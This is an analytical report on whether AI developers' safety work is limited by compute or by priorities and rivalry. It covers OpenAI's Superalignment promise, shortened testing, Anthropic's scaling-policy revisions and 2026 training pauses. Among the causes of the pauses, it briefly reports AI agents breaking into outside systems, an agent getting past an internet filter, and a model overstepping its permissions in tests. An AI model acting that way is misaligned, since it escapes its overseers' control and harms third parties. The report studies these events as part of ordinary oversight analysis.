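The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, has outside experts grade each developer for its AI Safety Index, which Finke calls a much better version of his own comparison. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, SpaceXAI (then xAI) and three Chinese developers, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), received grades in the D range.

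The experts grade companies on matters such as risk assessments, safety policies, governance and openness. A developer can improve several of these using few chips, for instance by publishing a policy it already follows. It can also spend heavily on secret research and get little credit. The grades therefore help identify companies that neglect safety in general, but they do not measure the resources devoted to it.

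### Do the richest developers do the most?

If a shortage of resources were the main reason for low safety effort, the developers with the most resources should make the greatest effort. Without comparable spending figures, the test has to rely on a crude substitute, Finke's account of how people in his social circle rank companies by the resources they devote to making AI go well. Anthropic comes first. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines, a young American company, tie for second. Meta, SpaceXAI and the French developer Mistral share the next place, and Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba come last.

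The table lists these reputations alongside Epoch AI's estimates of compute in December 2025. The last column gives the share of compute each developer would need to devote to safety to match the amount Anthropic would use at 6 percent, assuming they all used the same fraction of their chips for research.

| Developer | Compute (million H100 equivalents) | Reputation for safety effort | Share that would match Anthropic's amount |
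|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | Second | 4.1% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | Second | 4.5% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | First | 6.0% |
| Meta | 1.00 | Third | 7.1% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | Third | 11.5% |

The two developers with the least compute also have the weakest reputations, which gives the scarcity hypothesis some support, but with only five companies the pattern could be chance. Two pairs of companies are out of order, because Anthropic has a better reputation than OpenAI and Google DeepMind but less compute. Of the 30 ways to distribute these reputations among the five companies, 7 put at most two pairs out of order. A match at least this close would therefore occur about 23 percent of the time if compute and reputation were unrelated.

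Individual comparisons fit the hypothesis less well. OpenAI could match Anthropic's amount of safety compute with a smaller share of its chips, yet it has the weaker reputation. Meta had only slightly less compute than Anthropic, and the gap is smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. Meta is also one of the most profitable companies in the world, so scarcity can hardly explain why it ranks two places lower. Thinking Machines shares second place with OpenAI, but such a young company cannot have had anything close to the 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

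Size is also an imperfect measure of scarcity. A developer with a million chips is short of them if its customers want two million, while one with half as many may have some to spare. Even Anthropic, which has the best reputation for safety effort, has been short of chips. A proper test would require knowing what each company gave up by assigning another chip to safety, which no developer publishes.

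Both OpenAI and Anthropic gained compute very quickly. OpenAI's data-centre power rose more than ninefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Over roughly the same period, safety's share of publications rose at OpenAI and fell at Anthropic. If Finke's trends reflect real effort at all, either growing resources had opposite effects at the two companies or, more plausibly, something else mattered more. This is weak evidence, because secrecy and the choice of blog can badly distort his count.

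The Chinese developers seem to support the scarcity hypothesis better. American export controls limit their access to the most advanced chips, and Finke's acquaintances put all three in last place. A company that struggles to train a competitive model may feel it has no compute left for studying how that model could go wrong. However, the three have the same reputation despite large differences in wealth. Alibaba is a huge internet company with a cloud business, whereas DeepSeek is a small laboratory.

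All three companies are Chinese, which sets them apart from the American companies in several ways. They answer to a different government, compete in a different market, and may do safety work that English-speaking AI researchers never read about. The same judges might have ranked the companies differently if they had read Chinese-language publications and internal documents.

Distance from the frontier is another possible explanation. A developer whose models trail the best by a year has fewer new dangers to study and can learn from what the leaders publish. It may also devote all its resources to catching up. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) says Meta had enough money to build frontier models but had never produced one, and blames dysfunction and changes of leadership. Meta's low standing on safety could result from its position in the race, its management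 or its priorities, and more chips would not necessarily change any of these.

A company's priorities may also affect its resources. Researchers who left OpenAI founded Anthropic with safety as a stated aim, and its reputation for safety has probably helped it recruit staff and win cautious business customers. Wealth and safety effort could therefore be correlated even if extra money never caused any company to do more safety work.

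A ranking of eight or ten developers cannot separate the effects of at least four overlapping explanations. Adding more companies would help only a little, because few others train models near the frontier. Following a single developer through a sudden shortage or windfall would be more informative. Its founders, home country and stated aims would stay much the same, so a change in its safety share would be easier to attribute to the change in resources.

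## Cases in which safety work lost resources

OpenAI's Superalignment team comes close to such a test, because it spent ten months inside one fast-growing company that had publicly promised it compute. The evidence about the team varies in strength. OpenAI published the promise, and one of the team's leaders complained about chips under his own name, but most of the detail comes from anonymous sources. Two later cases, shorter safety tests at OpenAI and a weaker promise to pause at Anthropic, mainly concern time.

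### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and gave it four years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, led the team. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the problem "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

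OpenAI promised 20 percent of the compute it had "secured to date" in July 2023, so the amount promised would not grow with its fleet. If it had secured 100 units by then and its fleet later grew to 1,000, the promise would still be 20 units, or 2 percent of the new fleet, rather than 200.

OpenAI did grow by about that much. Its data-centre power rose more than ninefold in the two years to the end of 2025. The example is close to the real case if the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 roughly matched what it had at the end of that year.

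Some press accounts were unclear about this limit. The South China Morning Post wrote that OpenAI was dedicating 20 percent of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", which readers could take to include chips OpenAI had not yet obtained.

The schedule was unclear even to the team. A source told Fortune's AI editor that nobody had explained how to spread the 20 percent over four years (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). The table shows three possible readings of the promise. One unit is 1 percent of the work that the chips secured by July 2023 could do in a year.

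| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5 percent every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Little at first, most in the last year | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 |

Getting the compute late would have suited the team's research plan. The team wanted to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one and then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work. Until that system existed, the team may have had less use for a fifth of OpenAI's chips.

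OpenAI also promised the compute for work on the problem, not specifically to the team, and expected many other teams to contribute. It could therefore have counted the compute those teams used for that work toward the 20 percent.

### What happened to the team

Leike resigned in May 2024. He wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months, that "sometimes we were struggling for compute", and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He was describing a team he had run, but he had just lost a long argument with his employer.

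Kahn spoke to about six anonymous people familiar with the team's work. They said the team never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set each team's compute budget every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips between budget meetings. The sources said OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions.

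Neither McGrew nor Murati responded to Kahn, and OpenAI did not comment. Kahn's sources feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. Departing employees had to sign agreements that let OpenAI take back shares from anyone who criticised it. Altman, the chief executive, said OpenAI had never used that power and was changing the agreements.

Four people who worked on or closely with the team later put its resources at 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute. If the fleet had doubled since the promise, that would be 2 to 4 units a year on the scale used in the table. OpenAI would have been far short if the promise meant 20 percent a year, somewhat short if it meant 5 percent a year, and roughly on schedule if it planned to deliver most of the compute in the last year. Because the promise could be read in so many ways, the team could hardly use it to argue for more compute.

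One researcher also said that most of the team's compute came from OpenAI's oldest cluster, which had the company's worst chips. Members of the team believed that OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI disputes this.

Sutskever left in the same week as Leike. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining staff of about 25. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that the company would fold the team into its wider research. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, writes that OpenAI presented this as an alternative to keeping safety researchers isolated, and also thinks critics have good reason to be sceptical. Safety researchers may find it easier to influence the people building models if they work alongside them, but they no longer have a separate budget that outsiders can compare with a public promise.

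The team did publish research in December 2023, describing experiments in which a less powerful model controlled a more powerful one, as people may someday have to do with AI systems smarter than themselves. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage of compute held back more ambitious ideas. Outsiders can't tell how much those ideas would have achieved.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike for his work and replied that safety efforts had to keep up with "the stakes of each new model". They emphasized testing models under development more than theoretical work about future systems, and promised "rigorous testing".

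### From months of testing to days

Eleven months later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests, citing eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Staff and groups that assess the risks of new models had recently been given only days, with fewer resources and less thorough procedures. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) notes that the company used to allow months.

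OpenAI gave some testers less than a week for safety tests, compared with six months for GPT-4, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. A current tester, who was anonymous, said that OpenAI should now be more cautious. Some OpenAI researchers said that the company no longer rigorously tested models for risks such as help with biological weapons.

Going from six months to one week cuts testing time by 96 percent. OpenAI would need about 26 times as many testers to put in the same number of hours. Even that would not fully replace the lost time, because testers must wait for engineers to fix a weakness before they can check the repair.

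The comparison may exaggerate the decline in quality. GPT-4 was a new generation of model, while a minor update to an existing model needs fewer new tests. Automated tests can also save time. But neither point fully accounts for testers' reports that they could not do their work properly.

When a journalist asked about the report, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its policy for assessing and limiting severe risks. Such a policy can specify what to test, but it does not establish whether a few days are enough to test it well.

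Anthropic faced a similar problem in 2024 and responded by testing less often. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, had called for a full round of tests every three months. One round finished three days late because staff wanted to improve it, according to the company's update log (Anthropic, 2026). In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

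Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains in its changelog that the three-month testing schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. The October 2024 revision also replaced a rule about using 1 percent of compute to draw out a model's full abilities with a requirement that testers match the effort an attacker would probably make. The new standard may be better, but it is harder for outsiders to check.

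More recently, some safety tests have failed to keep pace with new models. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to help judge its models' biological risks (Anthropic, 2026). The results remained ambiguous, largely because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. If a trial takes six months and a company releases a stronger model every three, the results are two models out of date when they arrive. More chips would do little to help. The company would have to release models more slowly or rely on quicker tests that provide weaker evidence.

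### Anthropic's promise to pause

A promise to pause training reserves time for safety work that has fallen behind. The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards that each one required. Anthropic was to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as PC Gamer quotes the policy, if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures.

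The promise could also bring resources to safety work without any pause. If a missing safeguard can delay a launch, everyone who wants the launch has a reason to help finish the safeguard. Anthropic says the policy led it to develop better classifiers for blocking dangerous requests and answers, which it put into use with other stronger protections in May 2025. This is the company's own assessment, but it suggests that a developer can protect safety spending by making product launches depend on it.

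Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general promise. The remaining promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models. For now, that means models that could bring about two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year. The table lists Anthropic's promises for such models.

| Situation | Promise to delay |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
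| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Delay as needed until Anthropic's precautions are at least as good |
| A close race in which a competitor's precautions are weak or unknown | None |

Anthropic did not remove any existing protection, and it said in version 3.1 (April 2026) that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. The change therefore took no chips or staff from safety research. Safety researchers did lose a claim on future time, though the value of that claim is unclear.

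In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the old promise already had an escape clause. At first the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, it let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

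### Would stopping alone make the world safer?

Anthropic's main argument is that total risk depends on every developer. It says that if it stopped while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. The company says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

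An example shows when this argument works. Suppose a careful developer has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster if it builds advanced AI first, and a careless rival has a 30 percent chance. If each is equally likely to be first, the overall risk is 20 percent. If the careful developer stops, the rival will be first, and the risk rises to 30 percent. Stopping helps only if it leads the rival to reduce its risk to below 20 percent.

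But this assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. If both developers finish their systems and either system can independently cause one, the risk is 37 percent when both go ahead, since $1 - 0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.37$, and 30 percent when the careful developer stops. Stopping would then increase the risk only if losing that developer's research and influence raised the rival's risk above 37 percent.

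In Gan's race model, a developer that slows down alone still reduces the risk, but by much less than a rule that binds every developer would. However, all developers in the model give safety the same share of compute, so it doesn't account for Anthropic's worry that the frontier would lose an unusually careful company.

The new policy resembles Armstrong and colleagues' race model, in which the leader acts more safely the further ahead it is when everyone's capabilities are public. Anthropic promises to delay when it is clearly ahead, but not in a close race with a careless rival, where the model predicts the least safety.

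Anthropic gives other reasons for the change. It found the capability thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected, because tests often could not show whether a model had passed one. Government action on safety was slow. One company might also be unable to provide some of the safeguards that future models need. For example, a RAND report concluded that model weights could not currently be protected against top-priority operations by the most capable states, and that protecting them would probably require help from national security agencies.

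The old policy could also discourage honesty about whether a model had passed a threshold, because declaring that it had would require the company to adopt very costly safeguards or pause. Williams and Freund accept that this was a problem, and they conclude that admitting real constraints is better than leaving in place a promise that Anthropic would not keep.

Their main criticism is that the calculation should include how others react. A pause would require a sacrifice from Anthropic, so it would be believable evidence that the company considered the danger serious, and it could prompt governments or rivals to act. Calling the risk unacceptable in a report that defends a model's release would not have the same effect. Other companies copied parts of Anthropic's policy, so they may also copy its retreat without adopting its new reports.

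A promise can lead rivals to slow down only if they believe it. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. This makes it harder for any developer to reassure its rivals with a voluntary promise, even one it intends to keep.

Anthropic has replaced the old promise with published safety goals and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It describes the goals as public targets, not firm commitments. By April 2026 it had met two of them, one of which was to launch several ambitious security research projects. It also gave the trust that elects most of its board the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports.

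None of this guarantees a specific amount of safety work. The policy makes one official responsible for ensuring that its implementation gets "sufficient resources", but does not define an amount. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. Unlike a pause, this would not require the company to stop while its rivals continued.

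### Telling the causes apart

A shortage of chips can explain why some teams at OpenAI went without, but not why Superalignment was one of them. The power of OpenAI's data centres tripled during 2024, so the team ran short while the company's total was growing quickly. OpenAI has not published records of different teams' requests for extra chips, which would help identify the cause. If it refused half of all requests, including half of the safety team's, a general shortage would be a sufficient explanation. If it refused a tenth of all requests but nearly all of the safety team's, its leaders' priorities would be the more likely cause.

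The timing provides some evidence about internal politics. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, including Sutskever, fired Altman, who returned within days after a staff revolt. Sutskever never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's problems with compute worsened after this, and sources told him Sutskever had been the only member with enough influence to win chips. Another source said the problems had existed from the start. Both accounts could be true if chips were already scarce and losing Sutskever made the team's position worse. But a rise in customer demand at the same time would have looked much the same to the team.

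Leike's testimony concerns priorities as well as chips. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* quotes him as saying he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's "core priorities" for quite some time. Altman later told The New Yorker that his "vibes" did not fit "a lot of this traditional A.I.-safety stuff", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. Altman's remark supports Leike's account of a disagreement but is not evidence about any particular request for chips.

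It is hard to tell whether a company gives safety low priority or only doubts one kind of safety research. Altman and Brockman may have believed that testing current models would achieve more than Superalignment's work on future ones. If so, OpenAI would probably have moved resources from that work into testing. The 2025 reports of shorter and less thorough tests count against this explanation but do not rule it out, since OpenAI could have spent more on testing in total while spending less time on each model.

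Fear of rivals is a more likely cause of the shorter tests than a shortage of chips. The testers complained mainly about time, and the press accounts describe a company hurrying to release models before its competitors. But OpenAI's leaders did not give that reason, and a company without close rivals might also hurry to earn revenue sooner.

In a statement to Business Insider quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation as reasons. The role of rivalry is therefore better documented here than in either OpenAI case. However, blaming rivals is more flattering than admitting that safety had become a lower priority, and either motive would lead a company to drop a burdensome promise. Fear of rivals will no longer be a convincing explanation if Anthropic one day has a clear lead with a highly capable model, cannot show that the risk is contained,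 and still refuses to delay.

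## Cases in which developers gave up speed or revenue

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some training, held back finished models and reassigned engineers to safety work, while each was trying to stay ahead of the other. Almost every date and quantity comes from the companies' own statements, and neither has published the records an outsider would need to calculate how much capability research it gave up.

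The table lists the main cases. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. Reinforcement learning comes later and improves the model by trial and error.

| When (2026) | What the developer held back or moved | For how long | What came before | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February–June | Anthropic: release of its Mythos model | About four months | Anthropic judged the model too dangerous for the public | Chief executive's post |
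| August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release | Two weeks | Break-in at Hugging Face, strong cyber results from a new model | Company statement |
| August | OpenAI: its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | Same | Company statement |
| August | Anthropic: outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks | Break-ins by its own models | Company statement |
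| September | OpenAI: other training, testing and running of its most capable models with tools | No end date given | An agent got round internet restrictions | Company report |
| September | OpenAI: October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date given | The model overstepped its permissions in tests | Press reports |
| November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Anthropic | Essay and share prospectus |
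| November | Anthropic: use of each new frontier model for capability research | 14 days per model | AI was speeding up AI research | Essay |
| November | Anthropic: more than 100 staff, after dozens earlier | No end date given | Same decision as the training delay | Essay |

### OpenAI's pauses and a shelved model

During the August pause, OpenAI strengthened its research systems and attacked them to find weaknesses. Constantin reports that the company kept running smaller training jobs and evaluations to test its safeguards. Its largest planned run resumed on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Without the run's original start date, outsiders cannot tell how much the pause delayed it.

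Two events led to the pause. The first was the July break-in at Hugging Face. The second came on 7 August, when a model called Astra did so well in internal tests that OpenAI could not rule out a "critical" level of cyber risk under its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic said at the time that it did not need to slow down, but by the end of August it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

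OpenAI's September pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). OpenAI stopped that run. It also said it would pause all other training, evaluation and inference in which its most capable models use tools, and would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

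Like Anthropic's old promise to pause, this condition gives capability researchers a reason to help finish the safeguards. But OpenAI decides for itself when it is confident enough to resume, and the pressure to do so grows with every week of lost training.

On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model*. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI set for it. An agent that oversteps its permissions is a poor product, since a customer could lose data or be liable for a break-in, so OpenAI might have halted the rollout even if it cared only about revenue. The cost to the company depends on how much more GPT-6.1 would have earned than the models already on sale.

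OpenAI also gave safety as a reason for putting off its share offering until 2027, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). The delay moved no chips or staff to safety research. It may have spared the company some pressure from new shareholders while also reducing the money it raised for all its work.

### Accidents, test results and resignations

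OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's August measures came during a series of disclosures between July and September that AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had broken into outside organisations' systems. The timing suggests that both companies were responding to a shock rather than drawing on a steady safety budget, which would pay for precautions before an accident.

Safety spending after an accident tends to address the causes of that accident. After a summer of break-ins, it went to containment, monitoring and security. Slower research, such as work on whether a model hides its aims, may get less support. The extra effort can also fade as attention does. Moving 100 people to safety work for six weeks adds about 11.5 person-years, compared with 100 person-years every year if they stay.

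Anthropic has also delayed models when no accident prompted it to. It finished training the first version of Claude in the summer of 2022, but Amodei held it back for more safety tests, partly to avoid setting off a race. The race began anyway when OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. The delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*. Amodei told the magazine that he suspected he had made the right decision, but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

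In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was almost ready for launch, might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were about to release models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He ordered more tests anyway. After nearly a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) recounts the episode, drawing on a Bloomberg report.

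These cases show that a developer under competitive pressure can accept a delay when a test or a warning gives it a specific reason. Such delays are probably less common than the cases suggest, because companies have more reason to publicize launches they delayed than warnings they overruled.

Staff can also put pressure on developers. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*, an Anthropic safety employee wrote that he would give up his shares for a 1 percent better chance of getting through safely. Four days after Coxon's announcement, Amodei (2026) called for slower gains in capability in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave the recent speed of AI progress as his first reason, so the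 resignation may have affected only the timing of his call.

Scarce talent can favour safety, because a developer cannot easily replace researchers who leave over safety concerns. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) describes how Anthropic tries to use this scarcity. When a candidate joins because of one of its safety practices, he asks the new employee to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, other companies become much more interested in the practice. The newsletter writer Zvi likes the idea but warns that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice that had little to do with their choice, which would give rivals a false impression of what attracts talent.

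The rivalry continued during these weeks. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI researchers were celebrating a claimed solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous unsolved questions in mathematics. They had tried the problem after seeing rumours online that Anthropic had already solved it.

### Anthropic's pace up to October

It is harder to establish whether any of these measures slowed capability research. The best outside evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews and had access to internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use Claude for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic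 Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

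METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, though compute may still have grown. Its best guess is that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, mostly by assisting human researchers. If the causes simply add up, Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, rather than twice its old pace.

Chips may still have mattered, because METR's finding rules out only the compute used for training. Researchers who work with AI agents use a lot of compute to run them, so a developer could speed up its research by moving chips from customers to its own agents, without changing how fast its training runs grow.

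The index's tasks are easy to check, so it could exaggerate how much better the models are at messier work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said its newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because staff gave them with little thought and how fast one person works is different from how fast the company does.

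The acceleration is also hard to see from outside. Anthropic published an estimate of 1.7 times in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's estimate was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae. In a public report in August, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated 1.97 for one of the main indicators from a private version of that report, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

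Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the deletions made METR's work harder to check, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. His argument has some force, since publishing a method for faster research could intensify the race. But the deletions also protect Anthropic's lead, and readers cannot judge which purpose each one served.

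METR's figure says little about whether Anthropic's August measures worked. Suppose the company had otherwise moved at twice the old pace for a year and then stopped completely for three weeks. The average for the year would fall only from 2.0 to

$$2 \times \frac{49}{52} \approx 1.9$$

which is far too small a change to detect with such wide uncertainty. The measures paused only some kinds of training, so the real effect was probably smaller still. The finding does show that they left the company moving much faster than a year earlier. It cannot be used to judge the delay announced in November, because METR's work ended before the delay could affect the results.

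The doubling also matters because Anthropic's remaining promises to delay cover models that could double the 2018–2024 pace of progress. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic seems to have passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its policy. METR used a later baseline than the policy does, so its figure alone does not establish whether Anthropic has passed the threshold.

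### The six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January because it wanted higher standards of alignment and security first. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by then. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

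Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. A hundred people are about 2 percent of the 5,300 employees it had in September. That percentage understates the sacrifice, because people who can run a frontier training project are much scarcer than other employees.

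Much of the work concerns security. Anthropic has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and says it has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. That number alone is a poor measure of progress, since one serious flaw can matter more than thousands of trivial ones. Better security also protects the company's trade secrets, so a purely commercial developer would pay for some of it.

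Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, an essay by a software developer, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" as a risk to investors in its share prospectus, filed on 26 October. The critic argues that the company presented the same delay as a business risk before its shares were listed on 19 November and as leadership on safety afterwards.

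The prospectus also supports Anthropic's account. Even this critic believes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement there could expose the company to legal action. The document shows that Anthropic made the decision before the listing and warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress and reduce its revenue.

Another possibility is that Anthropic would have waited anyway. A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one group of models and would now spend the time and chips refining them. This is plausible because METR's report describes three unreleased models whose training finished in July, in August or September, and in September or October, so Anthropic had plenty of new models to work on in November. But if a new run would normally have started soon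 after the last one, a gap until January is a real interruption.

Other readers of the post replied that a fake pause would be a bad gamble for Anthropic, because an employee could expose it and the company would lose a lot of trust for a very small gain in speed. Their argument is a reason to believe the run started later than planned, but not that capability research as a whole slowed down. Compute logs of the kind Dean and Larsen propose could help show whether it did. If capability research used the same fraction of Anthropic's chips in December as in October, the delay mostly changed which experiments the company ran.

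Customers noticed little of the delays, because Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. But it paused the general release of newer frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and it postponed the full use of one model inside the company. Amodei calls these "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, but he has not said how much revenue they cost. He says the earlier delay of Mythos probably used up a good part of a lead of several months.

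Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, but the rise cannot be attributed to investors' reaction to the essay. A widely used set of stock indexes was adding the company at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy.

Zvi accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when doing so hurts the company. He adds that at other times it has no choice, and he considers even its best practices "woefully inadequate" for the danger.

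### How much time the measures buy

Amodei calls six weeks a substantial delay because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. But only one training run is delayed, and Anthropic's researchers can meanwhile keep improving their methods and experimenting with existing models, so the company may lose less than six weeks of progress.

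Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Starting the run with better methods probably recovers most of the lost time. In Gan's allocation model, moving one percentage point of compute out of capability research causes a delay of similar length, although the two models measure different endpoints.

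This estimate does not capture every way a delay can reduce danger. The benefit could be far greater than three extra days if the restricted clusters prevent the theft of one advanced model, or if the next model is better aligned because its developers cleaned up the training data first.

The 14-day wait could achieve more, though it looks less dramatic, because it applies to each new model. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make later models more capable. Alignment, security and safety researchers can use it immediately. Three training runs finished between July and October, roughly one every six weeks. At that rate, capability researchers would be without the newest model about a third of the time. They would lose only the newest model's improvement over the previous one, while safety researchers would have a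 temporary advantage.

Lifland estimates that the rule will delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks, if Anthropic keeps it throughout the period of rapid progress. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of office work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain, and the longer ones generously assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model.

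Amodei wants the law to impose that longer wait on every frontier developer. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, less than a quarter as long. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says* attributes the shorter wait to the need to balance safety against investors' demand for new models. The race models would predict this gap for a developer that waits while its rivals do not. Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and says Anthropic may lengthen the period.

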